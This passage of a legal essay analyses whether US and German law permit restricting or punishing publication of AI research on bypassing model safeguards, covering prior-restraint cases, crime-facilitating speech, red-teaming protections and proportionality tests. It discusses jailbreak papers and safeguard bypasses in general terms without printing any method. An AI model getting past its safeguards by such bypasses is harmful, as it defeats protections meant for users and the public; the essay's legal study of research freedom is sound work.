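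The Court relaxed these conditions for less direct controls. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sex shops and adult cinemas, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's leading opinion still required a deadline and prompt access to a court. But it did not require the city to start the lawsuit, because Dallas was licensing businesses rather than judging individual films. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit rule for park gatherings of more than 50 people. The *Freedman* procedures didn't apply because the rule applied regardless of what speakers would say, but the Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a judge review their decisions.

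A rule that lets an official block a paper because of its findings is much more like film censorship than a park permit requirement. Judge Betty Fletcher treated the export licence requirement for Bernstein's cipher the same way in an opinion that was later withdrawn.

### How the June letter scores

A judge might never apply these conditions to the June letter, because it restricted access to a service, which the government can ordinarily regulate as commerce. But the Commerce Department could use the same kind of letter to restrict something closer to a paper, such as an unpublished training method or research code that a company shares with a few partners. That letter would be hard to defend under these conditions.

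**The export control fails the test of clear standards.** The legal test was an "unacceptable risk" of diversion, and Lutnick did not explain how the models met it. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked what evidence the department had required, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access.

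**The letter fails on speed.** *Freedman* requires a time limit that the applicant can rely on from the start, and the letter had no end date. The ordinary rules allow up to 90 days for a decision on a licence application, and a disagreement between agencies can then go to the president. The controls ended after 18 days, but only because the company negotiated and the department chose to withdraw them.

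**The control mostly fails the test of court review.** Neither the letter nor the regulations provide for a prompt hearing before a judge. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers. It generally can't bring the ordinary claim that officials ignored the evidence, which Anthropic would most have wanted to make.

The control fails the requirement that the state carry the burden, because Anthropic had to apply for permission and the government did not have to prove anything to anyone outside the executive branch. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter did not even need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications.

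The government would reply that an emergency leaves no time for procedure. That could justify a few days' delay while officials collect evidence and find a judge, but not a letter without reasons or an end date. A company singled out like this might also claim retaliation, as Anthropic did in its case against the Department of War. Hegseth, the department's secretary, celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel the company.

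### Printable guns

American courts have considered export control of files posted online most fully in the litigation over Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson. In May 2013 it posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol, and people downloaded them more than 100,000 times within days. The State Department, which then controlled such exports, told the company that it might need a licence and should remove the files until officials had decided, which took about two years.

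The company sued, and in *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State* (2016) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and its neighbours, refused a preliminary injunction by two votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the files. It reasoned that wrongly keeping them offline would harm the company temporarily, while wrongly allowing them would leave them on the internet forever.

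Judge Robert Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article. Both arguments are weak because almost any digital publication is irreversible, so relying on irreversibility alone would defeat nearly every author at this early stage. Judge Edith Jones dissented, partly because the licensing scheme lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Her view had some support from Justice Department lawyers, who had advised in 1978 that similar licence rules were unconstitutional when applied to private researchers' ideas about cryptography.

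The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but a group of states persuaded a judge in Seattle to block the arrangement. The government then moved most of these files to the Commerce Department's rules. Those rules exclude published information, but since 2020 they have made an exception for files that are ready for a printer or machine tool to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver. Such a file remains controlled even if it is on the open internet, while a published written explanation of how the gun works is not controlled.

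This is probably the most useful part of the affair for AI research. Commerce could try a similar exception for ready-to-run attack code without restricting the accompanying paper. Such a rule would still need licensing safeguards, and the Fifth Circuit's decision would be weak authority for it because the majority did not decide the merits.

### Release-approval bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let a new Commerce Department regulator block dangerous AI models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three concern the release of models, so they would not directly require anyone to submit a paper.

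Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a classic licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If a company keeps a commercial model on its own servers, a court would probably treat the requirement as product regulation and apply a lenient test. But a university releasing weights so that other scientists can repeat an experiment could argue that it needs permission to communicate. It would also ask how soon the regulator must answer and what happens if it doesn't.

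Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Unless officials adopted precise criteria, developers couldn't predict a refusal and judges would have little to review it against. The four House members faulted the June letter for much the same vagueness.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Liability applies after the harm occurs, so it is not a prior restraint. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which regulates training and only indirectly affects what researchers can publish. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, which is enough time to write standards. All three proposals would be more likely to survive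 a court challenge if they expressly excluded published research, as the export rules do.

### China's draft

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. On access, it is therefore narrower than the American order of June, which cut off foreign users of a model that stayed on the company's servers. The Chinese draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases.

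China's exemption for papers looks similar to the American one but may protect authors less. The American exemption also covers the steps before publication, including sending a draft to a foreign reviewer. China's applies to technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne, so an author might still need permission before publishing a new result on a listed technology. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Article 47 of China's constitution guarantees the freedom to engage in scientific research, but Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating the constitution, so an author there would have to rely on the wording of the exemption and on the officials who apply it.

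## Test a criminal penalty or a lawsuit against researchers who publish

A prosecutor who acts after publication doesn't have to overcome the presumption against prior restraints. Even so, American courts rarely punish people for publishing true information. Most exceptions involve people who meant to help criminals, or who helped someone they knew was planning a crime. Security researchers have usually faced threatening letters or hurried lawsuits instead, often over how they got into a system or which copyright lock they broke.

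### Incitement and instructions

The Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) set the best-known limit on punishing dangerous speech. A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally, where he spoke on film of possible "revengeance" against the government. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence. The Court reversed, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker is trying to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

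That test would protect an essay arguing that people should break the safeguards on AI models, but it is poorly suited to a working method for breaking them. Volokh's 2005 law review article *Crime-Facilitating Speech* explains why. A criminal needs a motive, some know-how and usually a fair chance of escaping punishment. Advocacy affects the motive, generally over a long time, and other people can argue back. Instructions supply the know-how at once, and no counterargument can remove it. A bomb recipe is as useful to a patient criminal months before the attack as on the day before, so requiring imminence makes little sense for instructions.

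### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry killed three people in Maryland for money, following advice from *Hit Man*, a mail-order book that called itself "an instruction book on murder". The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought *Brandenburg* protected the book.

The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Judge J. Michael Luttig (1997) wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not the teaching of criminal techniques. He relied on cases in which courts had refused to excuse people who sold drug recipes by mail, coached taxpayers in filing false returns, or distributed a computer program for recording illegal bets.

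Paladin had made the case unusually easy by agreeing, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. Luttig added that a jury could have inferred this intent anyway from the book's declared purpose, its encouragement of murder, Paladin's marketing and the lack of a believable lawful use. But he accepted that the First Amendment may bar liability where a publisher merely knew or could foresee that somebody might misuse the information. That reservation covers nearly every security paper, since researchers can always foresee misuse.

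No jury decided what Paladin intended. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the publisher's insurer would not risk a trial, according to *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, an account from the book publishers' association IBPA. Paladin withdrew the book.

A paper explaining why a safeguard fails has an obvious lawful use, because developers need the explanation to repair the safeguard. Someone who sells the same information on a forum for fraudsters and advertises it as a way past fraud controls looks much more like Paladin.

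### Weapons instructions and help for terrorist groups

Congress has written one criminal law specifically about dangerous instructions, Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code. Added in 1999, it covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction. The text in TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 842* makes it a crime to distribute information about making or using such a weapon with the intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, or to give it to a person while knowing that this person intends such a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes the law in the same way.

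An academic who posts a paper publicly normally meets neither condition. The law also does not cover attacks on software or ciphers as such. It could matter for a jailbreak paper that reprints weapons instructions a model produced, though prosecutors would still have to prove the author's intent or knowledge. Cutting those passages takes little away from the paper, because readers rarely need them to understand how the safeguard failed.

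The government doesn't always have to prove that a defendant wanted to cause harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach a Kurdish group to use international law and petition the United Nations. The State Department had designated the group a terrorist organization, and federal law prohibits knowingly giving such groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The Supreme Court held that the government need only prove that the activists knew about the designation or the group's terrorism, even if they wanted to promote peace.

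The justices applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny and still upheld the law as applied to these activists. They emphasized that the law left people free to speak independently about the group, even in its favor. The law therefore does not cover an AI researcher who publishes openly, but a researcher who trains members of a designated group to test models could commit a crime even if the training seemed harmless.

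Another part of the ruling may be more useful to government lawyers. The Supreme Court deferred to officials' factual conclusions about how the training could help terrorists, noting that such conclusions often rest on informed judgment instead of concrete evidence. A prosecutor might ask for the same deference about the danger of a jailbreak. That request should fail when the research is published openly, because the Court approved a narrow ban on coordinated help to listed groups and expressly left harder cases undecided.

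### How much should intent matter?

The Supreme Court had never squarely decided when the First Amendment protects what Volokh calls crime-facilitating speech. He defines this as communication that, intentionally or not, gives people information that makes crimes or similar harms easier or safer to commit. This includes a murder manual, an article about a software flaw and a news report that reveals a wiretap.

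Most such information also has lawful uses, and the publisher usually can't tell which readers will misuse it. Honest readers often need the details. For example, a critic who says that criminals can easily defeat a system for tracing bullets will persuade few people if the critic isn't allowed to explain how. An AI researcher who reports that a safeguard is weak has the same problem if nobody can examine the evidence.

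Volokh would therefore protect crime-facilitating speech with three exceptions:

- The speaker tells a few people who the speaker knows are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The information has almost no lawful use, as with other people's passwords.
- The information could help cause extraordinary harm, which he puts at tens of thousands of deaths in one incident.

He is confident about the first and more tentative about the other two.

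He rejects intent as the dividing line, although the Justice Department and leading courts have favored it. Juries would have to guess at motives, and might guess badly when an author holds unpopular opinions. An intent test also produces odd results. Paladin probably wanted money and would have preferred that no reader kill anyone, so on a strict view it lacked the intent it had stipulated to. In 2002 Sherman Austin pleaded guilty under section 842(p) over a website with bomb-making information. David Touretzky, a computer scientist who despised Austin's politics, reposted the material so that people could judge the prosecution for themselves. The copy was as useful to a bomber as the original, but Touretzky's purpose was lawful.

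These objections are strong, but courts and statutes still focus on intent, so an author should plan for an intent test. The choice of rule would change some outcomes. Under Volokh's rule, a spiteful author could usually publish a flaw that defenders need to know about, but could be sued under *Rice*. A well-meaning biologist who published a method for making a pandemic virus would probably be safe under *Rice* but not under the third exception.

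Under that exception, judges would not estimate how likely the catastrophe is, because Volokh thinks they can't do it reliably. But a test that considers only the size of the harm repeats the mistake in the hydrogen bomb case. His high threshold makes this less of a problem, and it would exclude most AI findings. Bank fraud made possible by a broken cipher would be a disaster but would fall far below that threshold.

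### When a reader misuses the paper

A victim of a cyberattack might sue the researchers whose paper the attacker had read. The suit would probably fail if it claimed only that they were careless. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Tone (2026) notes in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that courts have ruled similarly on a nursing textbook and a metalworking manual. He writes for FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes broad liability.

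Plaintiffs who allege aiding and abetting would also have to contend with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim by a terrorism victim's family because it rested mostly on Twitter's failure to act. Publishing is an act, so the comparison is imperfect, but a victim's family would still have to show much more than that the attacker found the paper useful. Tone cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Those plaintiffs are suing over what a product told its users, so their cases mostly don't involve researchers who publish papers.

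### Felten's paper and the subway talk

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove hidden watermarks from music files. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues defeated the watermarks. They gave up any prize money because accepting it meant keeping their methods secret. They then prepared a paper for a conference in Pittsburgh the following April.

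On 9 April 2001 Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer for the recording industry, warned Felten in a letter that publication could lead to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). That law, which the film studios had used against the hacker magazine *2600*, prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works and distributing tools for doing so. Oppenheim sent copies to Princeton's lawyer and the conference's program chair. The authors withdrew the paper on 26 April.

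The industry then said it had never intended to sue. Felten went to court in June to establish his right to publish, and his team presented the work at another conference in August. A judge dismissed the case in November because there was no longer a real dispute. One letter had delayed the paper by almost four months without anyone having to prove it was illegal.

In the transit-card case, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to talk about flaws in Boston's subway tickets at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2008. They met transit officials a few days beforehand. The transit authority sued on Friday 8 August, and the next day Judge Douglas Woodlock ordered the students not to reveal information that would materially help anyone attack the fare system. They canceled their Sunday talk.

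The order did not keep the information secret. Conference attendees already had the slides on a CD, and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to a public court filing. On 19 August Judge George O'Toole refused the authority's request to extend the order for five months. He thought the federal computer-misuse law was unlikely to cover a talk to an audience, because the relevant provision concerned sending harmful code to a computer. The authority later dropped the suit, and the students agreed to help it fix the system.

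The order lasted ten days, long enough to stop the talk. Researchers scheduled to speak at a conference should therefore have a lawyer available before they notify anyone who might sue. European judges have heard similar disputes over car locks and chip cards.

Prosecutors made a worse mistake in the case of Bret McDanel, who had e-mailed customers of his former employer about a flaw in its messaging service. A court convicted him of computer misuse, and he spent 16 months in prison. In 2003 the government asked the appeals court to reverse the conviction. According to Volokh, the government explained that describing a flaw could be a crime only if the speaker intended to help people break in, and that the trial had not proved McDanel had that intent.

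### Green v. Department of Justice

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book about security flaws and include working code in it. He and Andrew Huang, an engineer who wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video, argued that the DMCA violated the First Amendment.

In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit refused to block enforcement of the law against either Green or Huang. The government had conceded that Green's book would not violate the DMCA, so he faced no threat of prosecution. The court ruled against Huang on the merits, holding that the law targets what code does, not what it expresses. It applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the law would probably survive. In 2024 the same court rejected a broader challenge to the law.

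It took Green six years of litigation to get the assurance he needed, and it covered only his own book. The ruling is much less reassuring for someone who distributes a ready-made tool.

### AI red-teaming in 2026

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. No federal statute specifically protects people who do this to AI models, so they rely on several partial protections.

**Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search did not violate the Act. A tester who types requests the developer forbids into an ordinary account has a similar defense. The developer could answer that its safeguards close off part of the system, and the Court did not settle whether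 only technical barriers count as limits on access. Reading another customer's conversations or entering the developer's internal systems is much more clearly illegal.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing done carefully and mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can change it. A test for biased answers might not count as security research.

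**Copyright.** Every three years the Library of Congress can exempt activities from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on software, but it does not permit anyone to distribute tools. In October 2024 the Library refused a new exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, although the Justice Department's computer-crime section had supported it. The Copyright Office concluded that researchers' main problems were account suspensions and contract terms, which an exemption would not solve. That reasoning also helps researchers a little, since it suggests that prompting a model on the developer's own servers may not break a digital lock. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

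Most large AI developers' terms of service prohibit users from bypassing safeguards, and a developer can close an account without going to court. A lawsuit is harder to win if the company's real complaint is about what the user published. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social media company X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts from the platform and published critical reports. X framed much of its case as a breach of contract, but the judge concluded that it was trying to punish the group for its speech.

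**Safe-harbor promises.** In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to waive conflicting terms of service.

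Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and some programs require researchers to keep their findings confidential in return. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal way past its biological safeguards but put all prompts, answers and findings under a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who wants to publish should check for such a clause before starting, because courts generally enforce private confidentiality agreements.

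### Facts that expose an author

Unauthorized access is the most dangerous fact on the list for a researcher, because the First Amendment does not excuse a break-in even if the resulting paper is valuable. Intent is the second most dangerous, and the other facts often matter as evidence of intent.

| Fact | Safer | More exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Records made during the project show a scientific or defensive purpose | The author promotes the method as a way to commit crimes |
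| Audience | The public, other researchers or the affected developer | A person the author knows is planning a crime, or a designated terrorist group |
| Specificity | The paper explains the weakness and includes only the detail needed to check it | The author releases a ready-to-run tool that works on systems in use |
| Access | The author used their own account or copy, or had written permission | The author used stolen credentials, read other people's data or left the agreed test area |
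| Prior notice | The developer knew of the flaw and had time to fix it | The developer learned of it when attackers did |

American law imposes no general duty to notify a developer before publishing, so publishing without notice is not in itself an offence. Notice is good evidence of a defensive purpose, but a hostile company also learns from it whom to sue and when the talk is scheduled. An author who expects a lawsuit can ask for a written promise not to sue before handing over the details.

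## Test a restriction under German and Swiss constitutional law

Under Article 5(3) of the Basic Law, any German government measure to suppress a paper raises three questions: whether the author was doing science, whether the state interfered, and whether it can justify the interference. The first two are usually easy to answer. German courts have apparently never ruled on a ban on a dangerous scientific paper, so for the third, lawyers rely on a few decisions about universities and genetic engineering and on a debate that began over bird flu research.

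### What counts as science

Only the Federal Constitutional Court can strike down a federal statute. In a 1973 case about how Lower Saxony ran its universities, it defined research as a serious and planned attempt to find the truth. It held that scientific freedom covers choosing the question and method, assessing the result and disseminating it.

This definition doesn't require the work to be useful, correct or peer-reviewed. A team that systematically tests a bypass on several AI models and reports how often it works is doing research, wherever it publishes. Someone who posts a list of working prompts on a forum, with no question in mind, probably isn't doing research. That person would have to rely on freedom of expression, which "general laws" can limit.

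Legal scholars have proposed narrower definitions that would protect only responsible research, protect only the thinking and not the experiments, or exclude work that might injure third parties. The Court has adopted none of these, and it protects even research that may put lives at risk. That seems right, because a judge who excluded dangerous research by definition would never have to ask the government for evidence of the danger. The exception is a deliberate attack on someone else's rights. In 1984 the Court held that a graffiti artist known as the Sprayer of Zurich could not rely on artistic freedom to paint other people's buildings. Scientific freedom would likewise not protect a researcher who broke into a developer's servers.

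### Company laboratories, universities and ministries

Companies have the right too. The Freiburg law professor Würtenberger extends it to private firms, their research staff and anyone who does research privately in *Schranken der Forschungsfreiheit und staatliche Schutzpflichten*, a paper for the German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament on ethical questions. Article 19(3) gives fundamental rights only to domestic legal persons, though the Court has extended this to companies from other EU countries. An American AI developer therefore could not rely on Article 5(3) in its own name, but its researchers in Munich could.

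The right to scientific freedom binds the state. Teetzmann (2014), in *Rechtsfragen der Sicherheit in der biologischen Forschung*, a legal opinion for the same council, explains that a German public university can assert this right against a ministry but must respect it in dealing with its own staff. A public university that orders a professor to withdraw a jailbreak paper is therefore interfering with a constitutional right. A private employer isn't bound directly, but a German court must take the constitution into account when it interprets the employment contract.

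Article 5(3) does not protect research that a ministry directs by instruction. If a federal agency tells its own engineers to test a model and keep the result confidential, the engineers cannot invoke scientific freedom against the agency.

Teetzmann defines interference broadly, as any steering of scientific work by the state, whether by an order or an official code of conduct. A recommendation interferes less than a command and needs less justification. He also considers a "comply or explain" rule, which lets researchers depart from a code if they give reasons. The harder it is in practice to declare a departure, the closer such a rule comes to a command. Grant conditions usually don't count as interference, but they can if they steer research beyond the funded project. The American rule in *AID v. AOSI* is similar on this last point.

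### Deciding whether and when to publish

The definition of scientific freedom includes dissemination, so a ban on publication or an enforced delay interferes with that freedom. The Court has not settled whether the state may force a scientist to publish.

That question came up in a dispute over open access. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Verfassungswidrigkeit der der Zweitveröffentlichungspflicht des wissenschaftlichen Personals von Hochschulen* (2026) concerned a 2014 law in Baden-Württemberg. Federal copyright law lets authors put the accepted manuscript of a mostly publicly funded article online for free a year after first publication, even if they have given a publisher exclusive rights. Baden-Württemberg told its universities to make this a duty. The University of Konstanz did so in December 2015, and a group of its professors sued.

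The professors argued that scientific freedom includes the freedom not to publish. When it introduced the law, however, the state government had argued that Article 5(3) obliges the state to maintain a working system of science, in which results circulate, and that this limits an author's freedom to decide, at least once the author has published the article.

On 24 March 2026 the Court struck down the law by six votes to two, but on a different ground. The rule took away the author's choice of whether, when and how to reuse a work, which made it copyright law, and only the federal parliament may legislate on copyright. The judges did not decide whether the rule violated scientific freedom, so the decision does not establish a "right not to publish".

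Still, the state's argument depended on the author having already chosen to publish once, so it gives little support to a law that would force a company to release a secret finding about an AI system's capabilities. Such a law would more plausibly rest on the public's need to know about a danger, which is a separate argument with its own burden of proof.

### Does the ban on censorship apply?

The first paragraph of Article 5 ends with the sentence "There shall be no censorship." German lawyers read this as prohibiting only systems that require authors to submit their work for official approval before they publish. It does not prohibit penalties after publication, and it generally doesn't stop a court from issuing an order against one paper. But the government cannot justify a system of prior approval, however good its reason.

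Lawyers disagree about whether the censorship ban protects scientists. The ban appears in the paragraph on opinion, the press, broadcasting and film, while science is covered two paragraphs later. Read literally, it would let a statute require clearance for scientific papers but not for newspaper articles. That would be odd, since the constitution gives science the stronger protection. A journal could also invoke the ban as part of the press. A court would therefore probably apply the ban, or reach the same result by treating a clearance system as almost impossible to justify.

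A law requiring a government panel to approve every paper on AI safeguards would probably violate the ban on censorship. A duty to notify the authorities would not be censorship if they had no power to block the paper, and neither is a private journal's independent decision to reject it. Institutions that the state finances almost entirely cannot get around the ban so easily by calling their rules self-regulation. Advisory bodies such as Germany's joint committee on security-relevant research avoid the problem as long as the scientist makes the final decision.

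### Limits that the text does not mention

Article 5(3) contains no limits, but the Court has found some elsewhere in the constitution. It set out the rule in a 1978 decision on Hesse's university law. The law required academics to consider the social consequences of their findings, and to inform a university body if they learned of results that could seriously endanger health, life or peaceful coexistence when used irresponsibly. Professors complained that this violated their freedom.

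The Court read the provision narrowly and let it stand. According to the passage Würtenberger quotes, judges must resolve such conflicts by interpreting the constitution as a whole, and scientific freedom does not automatically take priority over other constitutional values. But the Court also said that science serves state and society best when it is free from considerations of usefulness and political convenience. A government therefore cannot require researchers to prove a paper's benefit before allowing them to publish it.

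The decision is good authority for internal reporting, because the Hessian duty required researchers to warn colleagues and did not stop anyone from publishing. A German university would therefore be on fairly safe legal ground if it asked its AI researchers to report a dangerous jailbreak internally before posting it.

Only constitutional values can be weighed against scientific freedom, so the government's stated reason matters more than it does for an ordinary right. Life, health, property, privacy and the natural environment all qualify. In 2008 the Court also recognized a right to the confidentiality and integrity of a person's computer systems, which would help a government defend a restriction on attack methods. An AI company's reputation or a wish to avoid diplomatic embarrassment would not be enough.

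Parliament must also set the limits itself. Würtenberger argues that a statute should state clearly what facts justify a restriction and how severe it may be, leaving officials little room to weigh the competing interests themselves. A German statute with a test as loose as the "unacceptable risk" behind the June 2026 letter to Anthropic would be open to constitutional challenge for that reason alone.

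### The Genetic Engineering Act

The leading modern decision concerns genetically modified crops. Saxony-Anhalt's government challenged rules that included a public register of growing and testing sites and liability for farmers whose crops affected their neighbours' harvests. It argued that the threat of liability would make outdoor experiments much harder, perhaps impossible, for universities and other research institutes.

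The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld every provision. It held that because science could not yet assess the long-term consequences of genetic engineering, the legislature had "a particular duty of care", partly out of responsibility for future generations. Parliament could therefore act without proof that the crops did harm.

A government that wanted to restrict AI research would cite this judgment first. Modified plants can reproduce and spread, and the effects may be irreversible. Much the same is true of a file on the internet. But the law the Court upheld only set conditions on research. Researchers could go ahead with a release if they notified the authorities at least three working days beforehand and accepted liability. The Court approved the law after examining how it balanced the competing interests, so a complete ban on such experiments would probably have failed, although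 the Court did not say so.

Saxony-Anhalt's government objected that publishing the locations in the register would encourage activists to destroy the fields. The Court accepted the register anyway and treated public transparency as a legitimate aim in its own right. The judgment therefore supports a duty to tell the authorities or a developer about a dangerous AI finding much more strongly than a duty to keep quiet about it.

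### The argument over dangerous biology papers

German lawyers took up the question of publication bans after two laboratories altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. Würtenberger, who advised the Ethics Council, started from a position that favours researchers. He argued that research on such viruses also protects life, since nobody can prepare a vaccine without it, and that this adds to the weight of scientific freedom. In his view, restricting that freedom requires specific facts suggesting an attack, and general scenarios of terrorism are not enough. He compared this with the Court's 2006 decision on data screening, which let the police search the records of large numbers of people only in response to a concrete danger.

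He then relaxes the standard for publication bans, because the laboratory can continue its work and loses only the ability to communicate it. For a temporary ban, he would accept considerably weaker evidence of danger. He also doubts that such a ban can last, since every secret research result he knows of has eventually reached other researchers, and he wants the length of the ban to reflect this.

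I find the first half of that reasoning unconvincing. The Court lists dissemination alongside the choice of question and method, and publication is how other scientists discover that a result is wrong. An unchecked result can also endanger the people a ban is supposed to protect. If a paper about a weak safeguard stays secret, other developers cannot test their models for the same weakness. The time limit is a much better argument, because a delay of a few months only postpones the scientific exchange. Other ways to soften a ban include withholding only certain details, letting selected colleagues read the paper, and depositing the manuscript so that its authors can later prove they were first.

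Teetzmann places publication in the core of scientific freedom, together with the research question. He thinks that only a concrete danger to life can justify a binding restriction there, whereas even slight risks to health can justify rules about the surrounding conditions, such as laboratory safety. He sets three conditions for a publication ban:

- The paper creates risks to life that the benefits of the research do not outweigh. Here the state should give the author credit for possible benefits, and it must answer doubts about whether the risk would be just as great without the paper.
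- The state has no other way of reducing the risk.
- The ban does not restrict freedom of expression disproportionately under the European Convention on Human Rights, which in his view requires a high risk.

Würtenberger and Teetzmann would probably disagree about publishing a bypass that makes a model explain how to produce a pathogen, if there is no sign that anyone is planning an attack. Würtenberger's approach could allow a short ban if the evidence of danger was more than guesswork. Teetzmann's probably would not, because the danger is still abstract.

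A broader objection is that the whole debate rewards vagueness. When officials know little about who might misuse a paper, they tend to dwell on how many people could die, and let the size of the catastrophe make up for the missing evidence. The scientist has to name concrete benefits, while supporters of a restriction can win with a scenario. An author who has done nothing wrong is then banned from publishing because of what an unknown reader might do. On this view, a court should insist on verifiable facts about the threat, not just an imaginable chain of events leading to disaster.

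The objection also rests on the fact that publishing a method does not give readers the skill to use it. Growing a modified virus takes years of laboratory experience, much of which no paper contains, and turning the virus into a weapon takes still more. Calling a paper a "recipe" for a weapon ignores this. Even the strongest supporters of the objection would allow a restriction in rare cases, when someone could turn the published knowledge directly into a dangerous technology outside a high-security laboratory.

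That exception covers few biology papers, but it fits a working jailbreak prompt fairly well because the reader needs no laboratory or training to use it. German arguments for protecting virologists therefore apply less strongly to a jailbreak paper, at least to the part that contains the prompt. They still protect a description of the weakness and most accounts of how a model misbehaved. Only the objection's demand for facts remains, because an easily copied prompt may produce nothing worse than mildly offensive text.

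Banning research to prevent knowledge from arising is harder to defend than banning a paper. Nobody can reliably predict what a study will find, and a German ban would mostly send the research abroad, perhaps to places with weaker safeguards. A German order to stop AI research on cryptography, like the pause the NSA reportedly requested in 2026, would face these objections in addition to the others.

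A citizen who wants the state to ban a paper could invoke the state's duty under the Basic Law to protect life. However, the legislature has wide discretion over how to fulfil that duty, and a court intervenes only if the measures are wholly inadequate. Würtenberger thinks that a concrete terrorist threat might oblige the state to provide for temporary publication bans. Without such a threat, he considers codes of conduct and ethics committees adequate.

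### Four steps for a ban on working bypasses

Suppose the federal parliament passed a law under which anyone who publishes a working method for bypassing the safeguards of a publicly available AI model can go to prison for up to two years. The law has no exceptions and no end date.

The statute interferes with scientific freedom whenever the author is a researcher. It is not censorship, because the penalty comes after publication and nobody needs permission. The federal parliament may legislate on criminal law, so the statute avoids the problem that defeated Baden-Württemberg. Its wording is doubtful, though, because German criminal law requires precise offences and a reader cannot tell whether "working" includes a trick that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. If the statute survives that objection, the court applies the four-step proportionality test.

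**A legitimate aim.** The government would argue that bypassing AI safeguards helps people commit fraud, break into computers or build weapons. Preventing this serves property, computer security and life, which are all protected by the constitution. But companies also use safeguards to stop their models from swearing, reciting song lyrics or discussing a competitor. No constitutional value justifies prison for someone who shows how to make a chatbot swear. The aim therefore justifies only part of the law, and a court would have to interpret the law narrowly or strike down the rest.

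The government can easily show **suitability**, because a measure is suitable if it can help achieve the aim, even if it often fails. Foreign researchers will still publish bypasses and criminals will still trade them privately, but the ban would keep some methods away from casual users. The Court leaves such predictions largely to parliament.

**Necessity.** A measure is necessary if no milder one would work equally well. Parliament could instead require researchers to notify the developer and wait 90 days, but this would be less effective because some developers don't repair their models in time, and nobody can repair every copy of a model whose weights are public. Parliament could also rely on the existing penalties for fraud and hacking, but these do little against attackers whom the police cannot find. Forcing developers to repair faster would shift the burden to other people, so a court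 would not automatically consider it milder. The ban probably passes this step, partly because the word "working" limits its scope and lets an author publish once the method has stopped working. The government could show necessity more easily in biology, because a virus has no developer who can repair the weakness.

**Proportionality in the narrow sense.** At the last step, where the law is weakest, the court decides whether the importance of the protected interest and the probability of harm justify the severity of the restriction.

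The restriction is severe because scientists could go to prison for publishing. The developer controls how long it lasts and could keep a paper secret for years by not fixing the flaw. The protected interest may be as important as human life or hardly important at all, yet the penalty is the same. The law applies even if misuse is unlikely or thousands of people have already copied the method from a forum. Researchers also need working examples to check each other's claims and to find the same flaw in other models. I think the Court would strike the law down on this ground even if it accepted all the government's predictions about misuse.

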